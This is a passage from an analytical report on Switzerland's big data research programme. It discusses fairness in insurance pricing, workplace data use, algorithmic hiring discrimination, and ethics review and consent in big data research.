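Moral theories differ on how to weigh these effects. Utilitarians want the largest total benefit, so they favour accurate prices if these keep the market from collapsing or prevent accidents. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worst off. If group B is poor, they have reason to prefer the single price, but they would accept a wider gap between the groups if safer driving made insurance cheaper for B as well. Egalitarians object to the gap itself, but even they have reason to prefer unequal premiums to no insurance, because an uninsured accident would leave a poor driver further behind.

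Loi and Christen suggest two ways to decide without settling which theory is right. One is to score each algorithm under every principle and weight each score by the decision-maker's confidence in that principle. In their invented example, a compromise algorithm scores 7, an algorithm that avoids indirect discrimination but is commercially unsustainable scores 0, and the most accurate algorithm scores minus 81. The ranking is sensitive to the weights. If confidence in prioritarianism drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the compromise falls to minus 2 and the unsustainable algorithm ranks first. Loi and Christen warn against reading much precision into the numbers.

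The other method is to adopt a fairer algorithm only if it raises total benefit, helps the worst off, reduces inequality and is viable in a free market. Utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians could all agree to this. However, it gives the existing tariff a large advantage, because the conditions apply only to a new tariff, which must meet all of them.

How much accuracy insurers lose by making their models fairer is an empirical question, and later work is more encouraging than the philosophy. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* reports that fairer models reduced accuracy only modestly in one application. In some scenarios they improved the insurer's competitive position by attracting more low-risk drivers, though they still shifted costs between groups. Loi's later work moved closer to the industry's standard. Baumann and Loi (2023) defend "sufficiency",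 which requires that people with the same predicted risk cost the insurer the same on average, whichever group they belong to. In the example above, pricing by risk meets this requirement even though group B pays more.

### When a discount becomes pressure

Insurers need customers' data to price risks, so a customer who dislikes being asked for it is not necessarily being coerced. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* (Loi, Hauser and Christen, 2020) uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of coercion to distinguish coercive proposals from acceptable ones. It compares an insurer's proposal with the price the customer could reasonably have expected, and examines why the insurer changed that price.

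An insurer that charges everyone CHF 700 might introduce a tracking device. If it charges CHF 600 with the device and still charges CHF 700 without it, it is making an offer, and nobody loses an option. If it raises the price without the device to CHF 800 to collect data, it is making a threat, and a customer who accepts the device is coerced, even if a competitor would have sold her a policy without tracking. If it has to charge CHF 800 without the device because so many safe drivers have left, it is only giving a warning.

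The customer gets the same letter in the last two cases. Loi and colleagues admit that sometimes only insiders can tell a threat from a warning, and that even they may disagree. A supervisory authority could hardly enforce that distinction.

Their argument about the market as a whole is more useful for regulation because it doesn't assume bad intentions. If a new insurer sells only tracked policies and charges daytime drivers 500, they leave the old insurer, whose price rises towards 1,000 as mostly night drivers remain. A daytime driver who refuses tracking then pays almost twice what she costs to insure, although nobody has threatened her. Those who accept tracking are easier to pressure later, for instance by an employer or a jealous husband who demands to see the data.

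A regulator could prohibit the discounts, but people who don't mind tracking would then lose a saving. Loi and colleagues leave this dilemma open because there is too little evidence on which loss is greater. But their argument weakens the case for relying on consent, as Swiss insurers have been told to do, because consent means less when refusing costs CHF 500 a year.

### Big data in the personnel department

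Changing jobs is harder than changing insurers, so employees have even less room to refuse. Antoinette Weibel, a management scholar in St. Gallen, and the labour lawyer Isabelle Wildhaber studied how personnel departments use big data and whether this damages employees' trust. No reliable Swiss data on the subject existed when they began, according to *Completed research projects*, a page of FAA-HSG, their university's institute for research on work.

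The University of St. Gallen's *Big Data or Big Brother* describes a plan in four parts:

1. Interviews with experts, who would also advise the team throughout the project.
2. A survey of 1,200 Swiss companies on their use of big data.
3. Case studies of leading companies.
4. A factorial survey, in which people judge invented situations whose details vary, so that researchers can isolate the effect of each detail.

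The figure of 1,200 is a target, not the number of replies. The SNSF reports that companies differed widely in how openly they collected data and how much say they gave employees, and that these differences led to different levels of trust. It gives neither a response rate nor the size of the effect. The finding is plausible, but without those figures an employer cannot use it to estimate how much a given practice would reduce trust.

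A later interview study, *Unleashing Employee-Employer Trust* (2024), co-written by Simon Schafheitle of the project team, compares trust in two workplaces that use a lot of technology. In one, employees' trust was "calculative", based on weighing costs and benefits. In the other, it was "identity-based", because employees identified with the employer's values. Leaders at the second workplace explained better why the company was introducing the technology. The 15 interviews suggest that explanations build trust, but it may also be that employers whom people already trust find it easier to explain themselves.

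Ulrich Leicht-Deobald, Weibel and other members of the team raised a different concern in a 2019 article on personal integrity, by which they mean consistency between a person's convictions, words and actions. They argue that software built for efficiency pushes employees towards compliance. A call-centre worker, for example, may believe that a frightened caller needs more time. If software scores her by the length of her calls, she can either give the caller that time and lose points or hurry the caller, and after enough such calls she may stop asking herself what is right.

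Managers who timed workers with stopwatches had the same effect long before big data, and a consistent score can protect a worker from a supervisor who dislikes her. But software is harder to argue with than a supervisor, because it looks objective and the reasons for its results are often hidden. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues recommend critical data literacy, ethical awareness, a role for employees in designing the systems, and private oversight by civil society. Their article is conceptual and does not measure how often employees give up their convictions.

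The lawyers Wildhaber and Ebert found gaps in Swiss employees' right to a say when employers introduce automated decision systems (*Beteiligung der Arbeitnehmenden beim Einsatz von ADM-Systemen am Arbeitsplatz*, 2023). In 2021, they and Jeremias Adams-Prassl proposed "privacy due diligence", which would make employers responsible for examining the risks to employees' privacy (FAA-HSG, *Publikationsverzeichnis SNF NFP 75*).

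### An applicant against the software

Job applicants have the weakest position. In 2019, Wildhaber, Melinda Lohmann and Gabriel Kasper analysed discrimination by algorithms under Swiss law, using predictive software in the workplace as their example. According to the SNSF's summary, the project found that Swiss laws are "ill-equipped" to deal with discriminatory systems in the workplace.

Suppose hiring software has learned from old personnel files that people with career breaks tend to resign early, and therefore ranks them low. More women than men take such breaks. The Swiss Gender Equality Act forbids indirect discrimination by sex, including in hiring, so a rejected woman appears to have a case. She then meets several obstacles:

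- She probably doesn't know that software ranked her, or what it did with her career break.
- The act makes proof easier in disputes over pay, promotion or dismissal, but not over hiring.
- She cannot demand the job. She can claim compensation of at most three months' salary, and must sue within three months of the rejection.

Applicants whom the software disadvantages because of their origin or religion have even less legal protection than those it disadvantages because of their sex. The Federal Constitution's ban on discrimination does not directly bind private employers, and no equivalent of the Gender Equality Act covers origin or religion. These applicants must rely on the general protection of personality in civil law. The Code of Obligations restricts employers to data that concern an employee's suitability for the job or are necessary for the employment contract. This should prevent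 them from buying an estimate of whether a candidate will have a child, a concern the SNSF raised in 2015. It offers little protection when a relevant criterion, such as work experience, excludes one group more than another.

### Certificates and new laws

The Steering Committee's Conclusion 3 calls for certification of big data applications. Once properties such as fairness, transparency and accountability were defined, companies could prove that their systems have them. Elsewhere in the Résumé, the SNSF suggests reversing the burden of proof, so that whoever is responsible for a system must show that it works correctly. One way to test this is to alter the data deliberately and see whether the output changes in ways it should not. Reversing the burden of proof would help rejected job applicants, because the employer or the software company would have to produce the evidence.

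Certification works less well for the 200 drivers. Each of the three tariffs is fair by one standard and unfair by another, so certifying a tariff simply as "fair" would be worthless. The certifier needs to know which standard applies to car insurance, and that is a political decision.

In Conclusion 7, the committee calls for more proactive regulation. It sees the power gap between those who collect data and those the data describe as inevitable in a free society. It wants legislators to identify realistic harms, protect the groups at risk and compensate people who suffer damage. This fits the Christen project's call for specific insurance rules, though committee member Rolf Weber also co-wrote the comparison with California.

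Switzerland has moved slowly since. The revised data protection act requires companies to tell people about important decisions made by software alone, and in many cases lets those people request a human review. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence and to adapt Swiss law mostly sector by sector, without a comprehensive act like the EU's. It ordered a draft covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, to be ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament must still debate a bill after the consultation, so new rules will not take effect soon.

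Two federal commissions, one against racism (EKR) and one for women's issues, requested a legal opinion on algorithmic discrimination. The opinion, *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* by Braun Binder, Thouvenin and Volz, found large gaps in Swiss protection against discrimination, both by algorithms and in general. The gaps are widest for racial discrimination in private law. In September 2025 the commissions responded with the EKR's *Empfehlungen Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, which call for a general equal treatment act. Florent Thouvenin and his colleagues had already found in 2019 that anti-discrimination law hardly limited insurers.

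Such an act would help the rejected applicant more than the convention will, because the convention applies fully to public authorities but lets each state choose how to deal with the risks from private companies. For group B, even a general act would have to specify when an accurate prediction justifies a higher price.

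## Consent and ethics review in research with large data sets

Researchers, like insurers and employers, can use data in ways that harm whole groups, including people who are not in the data. In *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research*, Ienca, Ferretti and colleagues (2018) mention a study that used neural networks to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. The users had arguably given up some privacy by making their profiles public, but anyone with such a method could apply it to a person who has never used a dating site, for instance in a country that punishes homosexuality.

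Researchers in two of the programme's projects studied who should check research with large data sets. Bernice Elger led one project in Basel, and Effy Vayena led the other, BEHALF ("Big-data-ethics-health framework"), at ETH Zurich. Both teams examined research ethics committees, which must approve certain studies on people before they start.

### Studies that no committee sees

The Swiss Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. A sociologist who studies friendships on Facebook may therefore not need ethics approval. Medical researchers don't need it if their data are anonymised. *Ethics review of big data research* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar exemption in the United States, while each EU member state decides for itself.

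The best-known example is the "emotional contagion" study of 2014. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their news feeds, to test whether moods spread online. American law did not require a review, because the data counted as non-identifiable and the researchers never dealt with the users directly. The rules for publicly funded research also did not apply to Facebook. The exemption makes little sense here, because using anonymous data does not make it harmless to try to change how people feel.

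Another of Ferretti and colleagues' examples is weaker. They say that Britain's National Health Service legally gave Google DeepMind 1.6 million pieces of identifiable patient data in 2015 without consent or ethics review, but the UK's Information Commissioner ruled in 2017 that the hospital trust involved had failed to comply with data protection law.

Research with anonymised data can still harm people, both because they may be re-identified and because some harm does not depend on identifying anyone. Both are problems for the argument that anonymised data should be exempt because research cannot hurt people whom nobody can identify. An app in Boston, for example, used residents' smartphones to detect potholes. If a city repairs the potholes detected this way, districts with many older or poorer residents, who own fewer smartphones, will get fewer repairs, even if the data are anonymised.

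### What the Basel team heard

Elger's team, with Maddalena Favaretto as lead researcher on this part, reviewed the literature on discrimination through data mining. From more than 2,300 search results, it kept 61 papers. They trace discrimination to several causes:

- Programmers choose what the software should predict and how to label the examples it learns from.
- The examples may reflect old prejudices, or include too few people from some groups.
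- Software may infer a characteristic that its programmers removed, for instance by using postcodes as a substitute for race.

The most common remedies were audits, data protection law and more transparency. The review is useful for identifying what could go wrong but not for estimating how often it does, because 38 of the 61 papers it covered were purely theoretical.

According to *What is your definition of Big Data?*, the team also interviewed 39 researchers between January 2018 and August 2019, 20 in Switzerland and 19 in the United States. The interviewees were 21 sociologists, 11 psychologists and seven data scientists. The regional ethics committee exempted the interview study from approval.

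Favaretto, De Clercq and colleagues (2020), in *First do no harm*, report that 19 of the 39 researchers named informed consent as an important principle, and 15 named privacy or anonymity. Only three referred to the Belmont Report or the Declaration of Helsinki, the classic documents of research ethics. Many doubted that their principles still worked in practice. An American psychologist thought it misguided to rely on consent alone, because people who sign up to Facebook or Reddit have no idea what they are agreeing to.

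Researchers also had difficulty with privacy. One American sociologist pointed out that someone may accept that their tweets and voting record are public but object when a researcher links them. A Swiss colleague complained that anonymisation sometimes destroys the information a study needs. Another noticed that being open about methods can expose participants, since a reader who knows where a web search started can retrace it.

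Some interviewees gave participants more control. In one Swiss study, people could see all the data about them, delete it and leave at any time. This is a better form of consent than a signature at the beginning, but it works only if the researchers are in contact with the participants, so it isn't possible for a team that buys anonymised phone records from a company.

Interviewees disagreed about who is responsible for protecting participants. Some thought it was the researchers' job, even when people had posted the information publicly. Others wanted companies and ethics committees to share the responsibility, partly because researchers don't control how a company collects its data.

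To study the legal side, Christophe Schneble interviewed data protection officers from the Swiss cantons that have universities and university hospitals, as well as hospital lawyers and American lawyers. His thesis, *Ethical and legal perspectives on big data in research* (Schneble Butz 2024), describes how the line between health data and other data is disappearing. A shopping list or data from a step counter may also reveal an illness, which undermines any law that gives special protection to health data.

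### Review for the whole life of a study

According to NRP 75's *Regulating big data research*, the Basel project drew two main conclusions: ethics committees should monitor projects throughout the life of the data, and legislators should avoid "Big Data exceptionalism", meaning separate rules for big data.

A committee reviewing a drug trial can read in the protocol who will take which drug and what the doctors will measure. In data mining, the researchers may not know at the start which patterns they will look for. Suppose a team collects hospital records to study infections, and two years later wants to link them with location data from phones. The committee approved the first use, but linking the two sources makes it easy to recognise individual patients. Under the Basel proposal, the committee would review the project again.

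Reviewing every project each year would add to the committees' work. Ferretti and colleagues describe committees that already have too many applications, with members who often work unpaid, so yearly reviews would probably become superficial. It would be more practical to require a new review only when a team adds a data source, shares the data or changes its purpose.

Eight of the 39 interviewees were unsure whether their own research counted as big data, and four more said it did not. Eleven of these twelve worked in Switzerland, where they made up more than half the sample. Professors who can't tell whether they use big data would find it hard to follow a law that applied only to it. This is a good argument against separate rules for big data, although the project does not make it. The figures also mean that some of the Swiss answers came from people with little direct experience of the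 subject.

The SNSF adds that the project wanted review boards to include big data specialists and private companies' research to undergo ethical assessment. The project considered scientific work too varied for one standard framework and preferred decisions based on context. That is sensible for difficult cases, but two committees could reach different decisions on the same application.

### BEHALF and the seven committees

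Vayena's project started from the perspective of ethics review committees. Ienca and colleagues found 1,093 publications on big data in health and kept 263 for analysis. Technical challenges, such as data quality and security, were more common than ethical or methodological ones. Among ethical concerns, privacy came up 146 times, informed consent 49 times, and fairness and justice 34 times.

Only 13 per cent of the publications, or about 35, made specific recommendations for ethics committees, and five of those drew on empirical research. A second review, *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues 2020), covered many guidelines and other non-binding documents, which varied widely.

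BEHALF researchers then interviewed members of all seven Swiss cantonal ethics committees. *The Challenges of Big Data for Research Ethics Committees* (Ferretti 2021) reports that the members had little experience with big data projects, too little expertise in data science, and no clear idea how to reduce the risks. This evidence is more convincing than researchers' complaints about their reviewers, because the reviewers were describing their own shortcomings. The suggested remedies were training, outside experts, temporary specialist boards and common practices.

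BEHALF found that scientists and app developers tend to equate ethics with obeying data protection law, and so overlook fairness, accountability and harm to groups.

In April 2020 Vayena's laboratory held a two-day online workshop on reforming ethics review. In the resulting article, Ferretti and 15 co-authors, one of them from Zurich's cantonal ethics committee, propose that committees review both studies that use anonymised data and partnerships between universities and companies, and that they consider the effects on society as well as on participants. They also propose that committees recruit computer scientists and involve the people whose data researchers use.

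Ferretti and colleagues suggest giving committees much more power by letting them assess a study after it ends and decide whether the results should be released. That might have stopped the publication of a method for guessing sexual orientation. But it would also let a committee suppress a finding because it is unwelcome, and the researchers themselves report that committees rarely disclose how they reach decisions. Reviewing a study before it starts is much easier to defend for these reasons.

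They also consider separate "data review boards" to relieve the ordinary committees of specialised work. They concede that several bodies could duplicate each other's work and make it unclear who is responsible, as has already happened in the United States. Separate boards also fit poorly with the Basel team's warning against treating big data as a special case. Adding a data scientist to each of the seven existing committees seems simpler, if enough data scientists are willing to serve.

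BEHALF had more practical effect than most of the programme's work on ethics. It produced a toolkit that ethics committees can use to test whether they are ready for big data research, and a checklist for reviewing projects. NRP 75's *Big data in health* reports that the project's findings also led swissethics, the committees' umbrella organisation, to modify and expand the templates that researchers use for their applications. However, the templates affect only researchers who have to apply, not those whose studies are exempt from review.

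Researchers whose projects fall outside the act can still ask the ethics committees for advice or a preliminary examination, using an online form available since June 2020, as swissethics director Pietro Gervasoni explained in *Advice from Switzerland's ethics committees on registries, biobanks, and research projects* (2020). Because these requests are voluntary, they will mostly come from researchers who already suspect a problem.

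### Three answers on consent

The programme produced three different views on the future of informed consent. Sabine Gless's project on data rights kept it as the crucial instrument for fair trade in data. The programme's task force on ethical, legal and social issues would partly replace it, while the Steering Committee would keep it and add other protection.

The task force gave its answer in its white paper, *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues of Big Data* (Ienca, Elger and colleagues), which Eleonora Viganò edited in 2022. Elger wrote the article on consent. According to the SNSF's summary, anonymisation would protect people's data, and they would be compensated appropriately if it failed. They would also be told clearly how others use their data.

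There are good reasons to look for a replacement for consent. Ienca and colleagues note that researchers often cannot get consent from millions of people whose records already exist. If researchers include only those who reply, their results may be wrong for everyone else. And, as the interviewees said, much of the consent people give online means very little.

But according to the SNSF's own Résumé, complete anonymisation is often unattainable, especially for whole genomes and GPS traces. The three answers therefore need testing on a case where anonymisation fails. Suppose a hospital removes the names from 10,000 patient records and gives the file to researchers. Two years later, somebody links a copy with leaked data from a fitness app and discovers that one of the patients, a teacher, has epilepsy.

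If the hospital had asked for consent, the teacher could have refused, and her record would not have been in the file. Neither of the other answers guarantees her that. But if she agreed, her consent does little for her now, because she can withdraw it but cannot recall the copies. In fairness, the Gless researchers were writing about trade in data, where a company can ask each customer, not about old hospital files.

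Under the white paper's proposal, she would be entitled to compensation, but she has to know what happened to claim it. If her school doesn't renew her contract, she may never find out why. Money also won't make her employer forget what it learned. Once the data have left the hospital, it is optimistic to expect, as the white paper does, that abuses would be unlikely or that someone would detect them early enough to prevent significant harm.

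Even when anonymisation works, the proposal also has a drawback for people who care about what their data is used for, and not only about privacy. According to the SNSF's summary, the protection would apply regardless of how people want their data to be used. The teacher may not want a tobacco company to use her records, however anonymous they are, but she would have no say.

In Conclusion 8, the Steering Committee calls for "specific protection mechanisms" to complement consent. Its most useful example is the data enclave. The records stay at the hospital, researchers send their analysis there, and only aggregated results come back. Nobody outside the hospital would have a file to link with the fitness data. A request about a very small group can still reveal a person, and hackers can attack the hospital. But an enclave prevents the most obvious form of the harm, whereas compensation comes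 only after the harm has happened.

The committee also suggests data trustees, better privacy standards and a centre of expertise for legal questions, perhaps within the National Cyber Security Centre. It does not say whether a study may go ahead when consent is impossible, the question addressed in the white paper.

For hospital records, the best arrangement is probably a data enclave, a right to object, and compensation that does not require victims to prove financial loss. The case for asking for consent first is stronger for genomes and location data. None of these measures protects groups. If a study finds that people with epilepsy take more sick leave, an employer can use the result against applicants whose records were not in the data. Researchers would not have needed these applicants' consent, and an ethics committee is the only body in these proposals that might have considered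 them beforehand.

### Sovereignty, guidelines and the data divide

The white paper also covers questions beyond research, including digital sovereignty. Viganò explains that the term can mean either a state's freedom to regulate and protect its citizens' data or a person's freedom to decide about their own. The two can conflict. If Switzerland required all health data to stay in the country, the state would have more control over the data, but a patient could no longer send her records to a specialist in Boston. Politicians who promise digital sovereignty should therefore specify whether they mean the state's or the individual's.

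The task force also suggests that governments might do better to issue guidelines than to pass laws, particularly on informed consent, because technology changes quickly and the existing rules are hard to understand. Guidelines are easier to update, but they cannot remove a statutory requirement for consent, and they do not normally give victims a right to compensation. The white paper's own plan for consent would need legislation.

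Markus Christen's article on the "big data divide" anticipated Conclusion 7. In that conclusion, the Steering Committee accepts the power gap as inevitable and asks legislators to protect those it harms. The task force adds that avoiding harm and ensuring fairness would then matter more than autonomy and privacy.

Protecting vulnerable people is more urgent, and a right to download one's data will not help someone who has no use for it. But the access rights in the revised Swiss data protection act and the EU's Data Act narrow the divide a little, and legislators could extend them, so "inevitable" is too strong. In his commentary in the white paper, David Shaw adds that vulnerable groups are also at risk in science, because researchers who never meet the people they study are distant from them in time, space and moral concern, which makes exploitation more likely.

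### Legal advice and the reuse of data

In Conclusion 2, the Steering Committee calls for affordable legal and ethical advice for research and development projects. It argues that a team without such expertise will leave data unused out of caution, even when using the data would be valuable and legal. It wants a service that gives researchers advice they can quote, helps them explain contentious projects to the public, and offers audits. Someone other than the project's adviser should do the audits, since advisers may otherwise end up checking their own advice.

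The programme had tried something similar through its task force, which set out to provide expertise for all NRP 75 projects. *ELSI-Task-Force for the National Research Programme "Big Data"* reports that the task force advised one project and one outside organisation. It also helped to organise four workshops. Its late start may partly explain why it advised so few projects. Another explanation, suggested by BEHALF's finding, is that researchers who think ethics means data protection will not ask for advice on anything else. A new service would have to approach projects itself.

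Researchers particularly need advice on secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one for which somebody collected them. For health data, the Human Research Act already has graded rules:

- Researchers who want to reuse genetic data in coded form, with a key in place of the name, need the patient's consent to research in general.
- For other coded health data, it is enough to inform patients and let them object.
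- If even that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, an ethics committee can allow the reuse, provided that the patient has not refused and the research matters more than the patient's interest in deciding.

Since 2014, Swiss law has partly replaced individual consent in medical research with review by an ethics committee. No equivalent system covers data from shops, phones or social media.

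Parliamentary motion 22.3890, submitted in August 2022, calls for a framework act on the secondary use of data. The act would set common principles and definitions for "data spaces", in which organisations share data, and create a basis for building the necessary infrastructure in strategically important fields. The National Council, the second chamber to vote, accepted the motion in summer 2023. The business association digitalswitzerland called this a milestone in its *Rückblick Sommersession Nationalrat* (2023).

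The Federal Office of Justice then began to examine what legal framework would make data easier to share and reuse, according to a study by the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property (IGE). Common definitions would help researchers, but the act will also have to specify when reuse needs consent and who pays if somebody re-identifies a patient.

Passing laws on data can be difficult even in a less sensitive field such as transport. In May 2025, the Federal Council sent Parliament a separate bill for a national mobility data infrastructure. The National Council approved it, but the Council of States rejected it, which sent it back to the National Council, as Netzwoche reported in *Plattform für Mobilitätsdaten hat es schwer im Bundeshaus* (2025).
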